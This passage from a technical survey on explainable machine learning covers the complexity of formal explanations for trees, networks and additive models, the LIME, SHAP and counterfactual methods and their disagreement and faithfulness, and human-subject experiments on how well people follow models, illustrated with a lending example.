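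Because there is only one minimal global reason, a computer can find it by starting with all the features and dropping them one at a time, keeping only the necessary ones. The order doesn't affect the answer. For a single decision, the same procedure finds a minimal reason, but it may not be a smallest one. In the earlier example of an applicant with an income, a guarantor and savings, a program that tried to drop the income first would end up with the other two. Finding a smallest local reason can require searching through a huge number of combinations, and for trees the problem is NP-complete.

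For neural networks, unlike trees, even checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, both for one decision and for all decisions. Finding a global reason takes only one such check per feature, while finding a smallest local reason may take exponentially many. Bassan and colleagues conclude that programs that prove statements about neural networks can handle the global task, at least in some cases, but not the local one.

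The global column also puts linear models in the same class as neural networks, though few people would call the two equally interpretable. The classes describe only how the worst cases grow, so they don't reflect the other things that make a linear model easier to read. They don't reflect size either. For a tree, "polynomial" means polynomial in the size of the tree, so a tree with a million endpoints counts as no less interpretable than one with four. This measure therefore doesn't account for Lipton's warning that size can matter more than type.

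Contrastive reasons, which are changes to the input that would reverse a decision, give another ordering of models by how hard they are to explain. Barceló and colleagues showed that finding a smallest contrastive reason for a single decision takes polynomial time for trees and is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for neural networks. If a tree refuses an applicant, a computer can count the conditions she fails to meet on each path that ends in acceptance. The path with the fewest unmet conditions shows the smallest change that would get her accepted. She may need this more than a shortest list of the facts that were sufficient for the refusal.

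### Paths with unnecessary conditions

People who call decision trees interpretable usually treat the path as the explanation. In the lending tree, the path "no guarantor, steady income" lists two features, although steady income alone determines the decision. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, investigated how bad this redundancy can get and how common it is.

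They prove that redundancy can be arbitrarily large. Take a model that says yes if any one of m features is present:

f(x₁, …, x_m) = x₁ or x₂ or … or x_m

Whichever feature the tree tests first, a "yes" determines the output and a "no" leaves the same problem with one feature fewer. The tree must therefore have a path on which m − 1 features are absent and the last one is present. If a lender accepted any of 20 kinds of security, someone with only the last kind tested would get an explanation with 20 conditions, 19 of them irrelevant. Reordering the tests or using a better learning program doesn't remove the problem, because every tree that computes this function exactly has to test some feature last.

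Izza and colleagues then examined 24 trees that others had published in textbooks, surveys and research papers. In every tree, between 11% and 80% of the paths were redundant. In one medical tree with 20 paths, 65% were redundant. They also trained trees on public datasets with two programs. On average, 32.1% of the paths were redundant for one program and 46.9% for the other. Some researchers use slower programs that search for the best possible small tree, often to make it easier to interpret. In four published trees from such programs, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant.

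Paths in deep trees can contain many more unnecessary tests. In one tree for a thyroid dataset, a path of length 40 could be reduced to reasons of five or six features. Part of that reduction may come from repetition, because the program that built the tree sometimes produces paths that test the same feature several times.

A program can easily remove the unnecessary conditions by testing one feature at a time. It tentatively drops the feature and checks whether the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different answer. If they do, the feature stays out. For trees from the first program, this took less than half a second per tree. The method can be quick even though finding a smallest reason is NP-complete, because it finds a minimal reason that is not always a smallest one.

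Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees in general are not interpretable if interpretability means having succinct explanations. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) likewise equates interpretability with short, irreducible explanations, partly because no rigorous definition is available. Someone who defines interpretability differently can accept every theorem and measurement and still call a small tree interpretable.

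A reader may also have good reasons to want the path, since it shows the tests the model carried out, in order, and each decision has only one. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) contrasts this single path with the sufficient reasons, which can be exponentially numerous even in shallow trees. For example, a tree might have six tests on every path and a different feature at each of its 63 test points, with each final test approving one answer and refusing the other. An applicant whose answers would get her approved at every final test has one path with six conditions but 3,263,442 minimal sufficient reasons.

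Giving her one of these reasons might mislead her about the others. The same paper suggests that a reason represents the rest well if it contains few features beyond those shared by all the reasons and omits few of the features that appear in any of them. For the applicant with both an income and a guarantor, the reasons {I} and {G} share no features, so neither represents the other.

The path is also easier to verify, because an applicant can follow it without looking at the rest of the tree. To see that her income alone was enough, she must look at the branch for people with a guarantor, which she never entered. In a large tree, she would have to trust a program to check every path to refusal. Unlike the path, the shorter explanation of her decision depends on facts about the whole model.

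Izza and colleagues partly follow this view, because they shorten the path instead of replacing it. They leave out reasons based on features that the path never tested, which they think offer little insight into it. They also keep the path's general conditions, such as "income of at most 10", which is more useful than "income of 0" even if the applicant's income was 0. A lender could combine the advantages by printing the whole path and marking the conditions that were enough for the decision. This would also avoid a danger that Izza and colleagues describe, that irrelevant conditions distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter.

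### Additive models

An *additive model* calculates a separate score for each feature and adds the scores. The explainable boosting machine is additive if it has no tables for pairs of features. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) compares three kinds of additive model, in which the scores come from smooth curves, boosted trees or small neural networks.

If each feature can take only a fixed, short list of values, finding smallest sufficient and contrastive reasons for a decision is in P for all three versions. The computer can list every score a feature could contribute, find the lowest and the highest, and continue much as it would with a linear model. This works even if the scores come from neural networks. For an unrestricted neural network, finding a smallest sufficient reason is in Σ₂ᴾ, so a network's decisions are much easier to explain if it treats each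 feature separately.

The result changes if features can take any value in a range. Models built from smooth curves remain easy to explain, but if the components are boosted trees or neural networks, even checking a proposed reason becomes coNP-hard. The computer can no longer list all the values, and finding the lowest score a single component can give may be hard. Bassan and colleagues were surprised that the result depends on the kind of input, because it does not for trees, forests and ordinary neural networks.

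Whole-model questions again follow a different pattern. When each feature can take only a few values, explaining one decision is easy, but deciding whether a feature is redundant for everyone is coNP-complete. With smooth curves and continuous inputs, the redundancy question is in P. This is probably because continuous scores can add up to any total within a range, which leaves no gaps like the one that made the telephone irrelevant.

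### Rules, forests and another meaning of "global"

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) uses parameterised complexity, which measures separately how quantities such as the size of the explanation or the number of trees in a forest affect the difficulty of a problem. An NP-hardness result alone does not show what makes the problem hard.

For a single tree, whether it is feasible to find the smallest sufficient reason depends on its size, k. A computer can try every set of k features, so the work grows roughly like nᵏ, where n is the number of features. With 100 features, there are about 75 million sets of five, which is manageable, and about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ordyniak and colleagues give evidence that no method can avoid this kind of growth. This matters less in practice because few applicants would want a reason with ten parts.

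Sets of if-then rules are harder to explain in this sense than trees, even though they look as readable. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is in P for a tree but coNP-hard for a set of rules, even if each rule has only a few conditions. The hardness is closely connected to checking whether a model gives the same answer to everybody. A computer can check this in a tree by looking at the endpoints. With rules, it has to work out whether they jointly cover every possible case, and many short rules can overlap in complicated ways.

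Random forests are hard to explain for a similar reason. Finding a minimal sufficient reason is coNP-hard even if every tree is tiny, as long as the number of trees can grow. An efficient method exists when the trees are few and small. These theorems are consistent with the disagreement over whether random forests are white or black boxes, since a forest can be hard to explain even when each of its trees is easy to explain.

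Ordyniak and colleagues, unlike Bassan and colleagues, define a global explanation as a combination of values that guarantees a particular answer for everyone who has those values. In the lending model, "has a guarantor" is a global explanation of approval, and "no income and no guarantor" is one of refusal. Under this definition, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the shortest global explanation of a tree, unless a standard assumption of parameterised complexity is false. The finding that trees are easier to explain as a whole therefore holds for a list of the features the tree uses, but probably not for the shortest rule that guarantees an answer.

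### Reasons that usually hold

Strict reasons can be too long to be useful, because a feature that matters to one person in a million still has to be in the global one. Many researchers therefore accept a set of features that fixes the output with probability at least δ, such as 0.95. For one decision, the condition is

Pr( f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S ) ≥ δ

where z is a random record. The global version averages this probability over all records x.

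Suppose the eight kinds of applicant in the lending example are equally common. The next table shows how often the decision stays the same when the features in the left column keep their values and the others vary at random.

| Features kept | An applicant with a guarantor and no income | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75% | 62.5% |
| I | 50% | 75% |
| G | 100% | 75% |
| I and G | 100% | 100% |

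For this applicant, adding "no steady income" to an empty explanation lowers the probability from 75% to 50%. With a threshold of 70%, the empty set would pass, because three quarters of applicants are approved, and {I} would fail. The smallest explanation of her approval would therefore contain nothing about her. The average never falls when a feature is added, but at 70%, {I} and {G} both pass as global reasons, so there is no longer a single minimal one.

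Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) prove in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that once removing features takes the average below the threshold, removing more cannot bring it back up. A program looking for a minimal global reason can therefore stop when removing any single remaining feature would take the average below the threshold. It cannot stop there when explaining a single decision, because a smaller set of features may pass after a larger one has failed. As a result, finding a minimal global reason for a decision tree takes polynomial time, while finding a minimal local one is NP-hard.

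The same contrast holds for neural networks and forests if the probabilities come from a fixed set of records, such as part of the training data. Bassan and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm can find a global reason whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest, but they prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any such bound for single decisions.

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) object that a fixed set of records covers a negligible part of the possible inputs to a model with many features. An explanation fitted to those records could miss combinations of features that matter for other inputs. Their method assumes that the features vary independently and that every value is possible. It sends chosen inputs to a black-box model and looks for the set of at most k features that best predicts the output. With high probability,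 the result is within a chosen error ε of the best possible.

The method's running time depends on the term (ck/ε)ᵏ, where k is the number of features in the list, c is the largest number of values a feature can take, and ε is the error. With yes/no features and an error of 0.1, this term is 216,000 for three features and 10 billion for five, so the guarantee is most practical for very short lists. In experiments on neural networks, the method found the best set more often than a simpler program that added features one by one, especially for larger sets. The assumption that features are independent is a serious limitation for lending, where income, age and savings tend to be correlated.

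### Worst cases and unproved assumptions

All the hardness results concern worst cases. A problem can be NP-hard because of a few cases that never come up in practice. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) calls it a misconception to treat such results as proof that a task is impractical. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for planning problems, can take exponential time but rarely does in practice. Programs that solve hard logic problems have also improved greatly over two decades. The hardness results also concern types of model, so they do not show that any particular model is hard to explain. For example, a neural network with three yes/no inputs has only eight input combinations to check.

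The theorems also cover only the kinds of explanation that researchers have defined, and they address how much computation an explanation requires rather than how well people understand it. Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the features, have a different pattern of cases that are easy or hard to compute. Experiments would be needed to show whether people find a linear model or a tree easier to follow.

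The differences between the complexity classes depend on unproved assumptions. If P were equal to NP, every problem in the table of smallest sufficient reasons would be in P, and the contrast between local and global explanations would disappear. P versus NP was still open in December 2026. The contrast for neural networks depends on the stronger assumption that Σ₂ᴾ is larger than coNP.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, was that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, needs exponential time. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the result came with a computer-checked proof. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presents Anthropic's own refutation, an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly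 than the number of variables, n. NP-hard explanation problems are still not easy, since nobody has a polynomial-time method for them, but NP-hardness alone is no longer a reason to expect fully exponential time.

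## Methods that explain single decisions and how they have been tested

Because proving an explanation correct can take so long, most people use faster methods, which estimate what mattered from the model's outputs for altered inputs. The best known are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, which date from 2016 and 2017.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply close to any one input. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), works as follows:

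1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from a text.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the weighted results, usually a sum that uses only a few features.
5. Report those features and their coefficients as the explanation.

Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

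Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, x is the input and z is an altered copy. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. The weight π_x(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D measures distance and σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.

The lender from the earlier example approves anyone with a steady income or a guarantor and ignores past defaults. Suppose an applicant has an income and no guarantor, and LIME uses each of the eight possible inputs once. If each changed feature halves a copy's weight, the fitted sum's coefficients are 2/3 for income and 1/3 for a guarantor. If each change divides the weight by ten, the coefficients are about 0.91 and 0.09. If all copies count equally, both are 1/2.

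LIME's user has to choose how wide a neighbourhood to use. The narrowest comes closest to showing what would happen if one fact about this applicant changed, while the widest describes the lender's policy. The UK Information Commissioner's Office says in its guidance, *Annexe 3*, that it remains unclear how to define the neighbourhood and that small changes in its scale can produce very different explanations.

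LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted newsgroup messages into those about atheism and those about Christianity. The program got 94% of test messages right, but LIME's explanation of a single message showed that it relied on words from the message header, such as "Posting". This suggested a general problem, and a count over the whole training set confirmed it. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

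### Shapley values

Game theorists use Shapley values to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its features, and called the method SHAP. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary. With n features, feature i receives

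φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, someone reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each changes the average output, and repeats this for every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its average change.

Suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. The lender approves 3/4 of them, so the average output is 3/4. For the applicant with an income and no guarantor, revealing the income first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, and revealing the missing guarantor then changes nothing. In the other order, revealing the missing guarantor lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2, and revealing the income then raises it to 1. Averaging the two orders gives income a score of (1/4 + 1/2)/2 = 3/8 and the guarantor a score of (0 − 1/4)/2 = −1/8.

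| Applicant | Output | Income | Guarantor | Past default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I = 1, G = 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| I = 1, G = 0 | 1 | 3/8 | −1/8 | 0 |
| I = 0, G = 1 | 1 | −1/8 | 3/8 | 0 |
| I = 0, G = 0 | 0 | −3/8 | −3/8 | 0 |

The values in each row add up to the gap between the output and the average. For the first two applicants, that gap is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

In the second row, the missing guarantor has a score of −1/8 even though the applicant's steady income alone secured approval. The score is negative because people without guarantors do worse on average, but a loan officer might misread it as a weakness in this application.

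The values also depend on the other applicants. If 90% of them had a steady income and half had a guarantor, the same applicant's income would score only 0.075, even though the model and her record were unchanged. The average output would be 0.95, so there would be little difference between her output and the average to divide among the features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the output among the features has three properties they considered desirable, including that the scores add up correctly and that a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. The proof does not settle what it means for a feature to be absent. If "absent" meant a value of zero instead of an average over other applicants, the applicant's income would score 1 and the missing guarantor 0.

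In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) call Shapley values the de facto standard for dividing credit among features. They compare eight versions that differ in how they treat absent features. Many versions assume that features vary independently, which the ICO warns can make the explanation unreliable when features are related.

### Counterfactual explanations

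Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have changed the result. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her loan because she earned £30,000 and would have approved it at £45,000. They argued that this can help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, without an explanation of the model's internal logic.

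To find a counterfactual x′ for an input x, a program searches for an input that is close to x and gives the desired output y′. It minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

and raises λ until the output is near enough to y′. The distance d decides which change counts as the smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features.

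Wachter and colleagues tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The network predicted slightly above-average results for one student, who had an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. The researchers asked what would have made the prediction exactly average. Ordinary squared distance gave an earlier grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4, while their recommended distance gave an exam score of 34 and left earlier grades unchanged. For another student, squared distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

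The network also treated Black students worse. When the program could change race, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, but those for white students did not change race. A white student who read only her own explanation would not have learned from it that the network used race. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual describes only some of what a decision depends on, and they consider large-scale statistical analysis a better way to find systematic bias.

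### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods. Of them, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal for which one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

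Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on four datasets. One measure, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Stricter measures also require those features to have the same rank or the same sign.

On records of criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Feature agreement was higher, but this is weak evidence of consistency because the model had only seven features and the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five from seven share at least three features, and random lists would have an average agreement of 0.71. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

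Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. A plain gradient measures how the output would respond if a feature changed, while Gradient×Input multiplies that by the feature's current value. A feature with a value of zero therefore always scores zero on Gradient×Input, however sensitive the model is to it. Krishna and colleagues found that these two methods consistently disagreed on the defendants' records, while each agreed closely with another gradient method.

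The lending example has a similar apparent conflict. LIME gives a guarantor a positive coefficient because having one helps, and SHAP gives the applicant's missing guarantor a negative score because lacking one hurts. Both are right, but a data scientist who compared only the signs would wrongly conclude that the methods disagree.

Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked 14 people who met such conflicts at work how they resolved them. Seven used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no way to resolve them. This is a small sample, but the interviews and experiments also showed that explanations often disagreed.

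Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that agreement between methods would not prove that their explanations are right, because several methods can share the same mistake. They propose requiring first that each method give consistent results across related uses, and then that different methods agree with one another.

The second requirement works best when the methods are independent, but many are not. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values if it uses particular weights and no penalty for complexity. Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and this version of SHAP agreed closely on photographs, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would mean identical rankings). Because both methods fit the same kind of sum, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

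*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, which makes the amount of disagreement something developers can adjust. This could make a model easier to explain, but agreement produced by training is not independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

### Instability

LIME makes its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. In a test on synthetic data, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable than LIME, although the two led to similar overall results.

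Explanations can also change when the input changes slightly. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measure this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output:

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x)‖ / ( |f(x + ε) − f(x)| + δ )

where δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower scores mean greater stability. None of their eight versions of SHAP was best on every measure. Those that concentrated the credit on a few features tended to be more sensitive to small changes in the input.

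An explanation can score high without being faulty. In the lending example, someone with both an income and a guarantor gets 1/8 for each. If she loses the guarantor, the lender still approves her, but the values become 3/8 and −1/8. The score is very high because the explanation has changed and the output has not. But the explanation should change, because her approval now depends entirely on her income, and a perfectly stable explanation would not show that.

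### Measured faithfulness

Researchers can test faithfulness directly only if they already know what the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore trained decision trees and sparse linear models that used at most ten words for any prediction, then checked how many of those words LIME found. It found over 90% of them on both sets of product reviews. The result is encouraging, but people could already understand these models without LIME.

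For a black box, however, "there is no ground-truth attribution against which to measure" (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026), so researchers use indirect tests, such as removing the features that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how quickly the model's confidence falls. *VARSHAP* (2025), which proposes a variant of SHAP based on how much the model's outputs vary, ranks methods by combining several such tests with measures of robustness and simplicity.

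Another indirect approach is metamorphic testing, which checks whether results change as they should when the input or the model changes in a known way. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies it to groups of models that predict about equally well. It reports a rank correlation for faithfulness, on which random explanations would score about 0:

| Dataset | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
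| California house prices | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Wine quality | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Both methods did far better than chance, but their scores fell by more than half on the wine data, which has 11 correlated chemical features. A good result on one problem therefore gives little reason to trust the same method on another.

A method can also correctly identify which features matter but be wrong about whether they raise or lower the output. An applicant who relied on it might change the right part of her application in a way that weakens it. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of artificially adjusting those features. The correlation for importance was modest, between 0.26 and 0.28, and there was no reliable correlation for direction of effect.

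### When a local explanation is informative

Even a perfectly calculated explanation may reveal nothing about other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, test this by asking which models an explanation rules out. Suppose someone knows that a model f belongs to a class F, such as all decision trees, and learns its output for x₀. The models still possible are

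F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

An explanation narrows the models in F_predict to F_explain, those that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. More exactly, for some sample size n, there must be a positive probability of drawing n random inputs on which some model in F_predict gives a set of answers that no model in F_explain can match.

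This is a low standard, because an explanation can meet it by narrowing down how the model could behave in just a tiny region around x₀. Many common explanations still fail it if the class of possible models is rich enough.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose gradient is bounded and changes gradually |
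| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule that usually holds nearby | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Rule that always holds | – | a tree of any depth |
| Some input with the opposite result | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Nearest input with the opposite result | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

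The failures all occur because a very flexible model can behave in almost any way in a tiny region without changing elsewhere. So for any set of predictions on a finite sample, there is another model that makes the same predictions and fits the explanation. SHAP uses a larger part of the input space than a gradient does, but deep trees are flexible enough to make it fail too. If two features always have the same value in real records, SHAP still depends on the model's outputs for records in which they differ, and those outputs can change without affecting any real applicant.

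Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have been approved at an income of £45,000. From this alone, she cannot infer that the model would approve her at £46,000. If the lender also guarantees that a higher income never counts against an applicant, she can infer that any income above £45,000 would be enough. She then knows one general fact about the model, which is far less than knowing the whole model.

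Perfect rules and nearest counterfactuals are the exceptions, because they give definite information about a whole region of inputs. The rule "No applicant without an income or a guarantor gets a loan" is informative whatever else the model does, provided somebody has checked it for exceptions. Günther and colleagues note that practical programs for finding counterfactuals are not guaranteed to find the nearest one.

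These theorems support the weak dependence claim, that understanding a decision requires some general knowledge of the model. A verified rule can supply that knowledge itself, but a gradient or a list of SHAP values must be combined with an additional fact about the model, such as a limit on its complexity.

Knowing such a limit may not help much in practice, because the proof uses samples of about 2ᴷ inputs for trees of depth K, which is 32 for depth five and over a million for depth 20. The negative results concern only what a person can conclude with certainty, and they allow for models far stranger than training usually produces. Someone with good evidence that a lender's model is fairly smooth could reasonably learn from its explanations. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work, and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for finding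 bugs.

### Building a global explanation from local ones

Günther and colleagues prove that, for their flexible classes of model, any finite number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative when taken together. For simpler models, whether collecting many explanations helps depends on how the analyst combines them.

Ribeiro and colleagues designed SP-LIME for people who have time to read only a few explanations. It scores a feature as more important if the feature has large coefficients in many explanations, then picks a small set of explanations that together mention the most important features. The chosen set is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage, but coverage measures only whether the explanations mention the important features. In the lending example, one explanation that mentions both income and a guarantor covers every feature the model uses, without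 showing whether an applicant needs one of them or both.

Analysts often average SHAP values instead, usually ignoring the signs so that positive and negative values do not cancel, as income's do in the lending table. In that table, the averages are 1/4 for income, 1/4 for a guarantor and 0 for past defaults. All ten possible models that use income and guarantors but not defaults get the same three numbers, so these averages, like a global sufficient reason, do not show an auditor how the lender combines the features. Averaging removed that information from the individual explanations.

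A global surrogate avoids this averaging, because the analyst trains it directly on the model's answers to many inputs. ICO describes an unavoidable tension, because the surrogate must be simple enough to understand and complex enough to represent the original. It recommends R² as a measure of fit:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

where f is the original output, g is the surrogate's output and f̄ is the average of f. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always gives the average scores 0.

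A surrogate can score very differently on R² and on fidelity, the share of matching decisions. The next table shows three surrogates for the lender, assuming all eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Surrogate | Fidelity | R² |
|---|---|---|
| approve everybody | 75% | −0.33 |
| approve anyone with a steady income | 75% | −0.33 |
| 1/4 + I/2 + G/2, approve if at least 1/2 | 100% | 0.67 |

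The weighted sum matches every decision, but its R² is only 0.67 because its scores are not exactly 0 or 1. Neither measure distinguishes the surrogate that correctly identifies income from the one that uses no information about the applicants.

In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) tested surrogates made of logical rules. They trained neural networks to predict which of two recipes a person would prefer, or whether the person would have no clear preference. The rules meant to imitate a whole network matched between 65% and 74% of its answers. The rules that matched most often had only 42% precision and 47% recall, which suggests that they imitated some of the three answers much better than others.

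Fossemò and colleagues also fitted rules near single pairs of recipes. Fidelity rose as they made the neighbourhood smaller, but the task also became easier. In the smallest neighbourhoods, the network could give the same answer to over 90% of the altered pairs, so a rule that always gave that answer would have looked faithful. The rules also became simpler. For 5% to 10% of the pairs, the program returned no rules, and the published averages exclude those pairs.

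Explaining many decisions individually can take longer than explaining the whole model. In one comparison, finding rules took about seven minutes for a single decision and almost two hours for the whole network. Explaining all 105 test decisions one by one would have taken nearly 12 hours.

### Test scores and human understanding

All these tests compare an explanation with a model or another explanation, so they do not measure whether anyone understands the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues ran some of their early tests on "simulated users", programs that automatically discounted any feature marked as untrustworthy. A real person might not notice such a feature, or might not realise that it was untrustworthy.

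Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether the usual scores predict how useful explanations are to people. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, each with one of the eight versions of SHAP or with no explanation. Scores for faithfulness and for concentrating on few features did not reliably predict whether participants found an explanation clear or felt confident in their decisions. No version made the participants more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. A developer who chose the version with the best scores could therefore end up with analysts who make as many mistakes as before but are more confident in their decisions.

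## Experiments on whether people can follow a decision or a model

Researchers have tested people's understanding of models mainly by asking them to predict an output, judge how changing the input would change it, or catch a mistake. In some experiments, participants get the model itself, and in others they get only explanations of its decisions.

### Running three models by hand

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, recruited 1,000 people online to do models' calculations themselves. They analysed 930 people's answers, excluding anyone who failed a simple sum or said they had not really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. For the tree, people followed a flowchart. For the regression, they filled in a worksheet, multiplying each input by its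 weight, adding up the results and converting the total into a yes or no. The network had the same kind of worksheet for each of its units, with one page per layer.

This part of the experiment measured simulatability, a person's ability to work out an output by hand. Slack and colleagues then changed one input value slightly and asked for the new output. For the regression and the network, people could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks to redo them in, so they had to judge what difference the change would make. Someone guessing would get each question right half the time and both right about a quarter of the time.

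| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did best with the tree. They also ran the network correctly more often than chance would predict, although some needed over half an hour. On the changed input, however, their 499 correct answers for the network were not significantly more than guessing would produce. This result depends partly on a strict correction. Slack and colleagues had considered 28 statistical tests, so they multiplied each p-value (the probability of a result at least this far from chance if everyone had guessed) by 28. The p-value here was about 0.03 before the correction and 0.78 after it, so some people may have had a slight idea of how the network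 would respond.

Of the 717 people who got the tree's original output right, 594 (83%) were also right about the changed input. For the neural network, 337 of the 556 who got the original output right (61%) were also right about the changed input. The other 219, a few of whom no doubt got the original output by luck, misjudged the effect of a small change to the input. This fits Creel's view that someone can trace every step of a network's run without knowing why it gave its answer.

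The way Slack and colleagues displayed the models may explain part of the tree's lead. On the regression worksheet, people had to calculate 1/(1 + 2.7⁻ᵗ), where t was their total, and answer "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. The result is at least 0.5 exactly when t is at least zero, so they could have skipped this hardest step and just checked whether t was negative. People did about equally well at running the regression and the network, which had nearly identical worksheets.

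The models were also much simpler than most real ones. The network had only three units in a layer. Slack and colleagues used synthetic data with two to five meaningless features, and every model classified its test data perfectly. They present their tasks as a minimum standard. A model fails if people cannot do the tasks, but passing would not show that people understand the whole model.

### Counting operations

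To predict how hard a model is to follow, Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to process one input. At each test in a tree, the computer looks up a value, checks whether the path has ended and chooses a branch. In their example tree, one input takes five tests and 17 operations, while another takes ten tests and 32 operations. Both counts equal 3d + 2, where d is the number of tests.

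The difficulty of following a tree therefore varies from decision to decision. By the same formula, the lender's small tree needs 5 operations for an applicant with a guarantor and 8 for anyone else. Each regression and network in the experiment needed the same number of operations for every input, because every input passed through all of its weights.

The operation count measures the work of following one decision, so it can be low even for an enormous model. The tree described earlier, with 20 tests on every path, needs only 62 operations per decision.

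The operation count predicted people's speed better than their accuracy. People took longer as the count rose, whichever model they used, but their accuracy clearly fell only with trees. They consistently failed on the largest networks, which needed more than 100 operations. No tree or regression in the experiment needed that many, so it is unclear whether the length of the calculation or the type of model caused these failures.

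### Clear and hidden versions of the same model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided comparing different types of model. They used one type, a linear regression that estimates apartment prices in New York, and varied how much of it people could see. Across four experiments, 3,800 people took part. The simpler version of the model calculated

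price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

and the longer version used all eight features listed for each apartment. Some participants saw the weights (the clear condition) and others saw only the inputs and the prediction (the black-box condition). On nearly all the apartments, the two versions gave the same prediction after rounding, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

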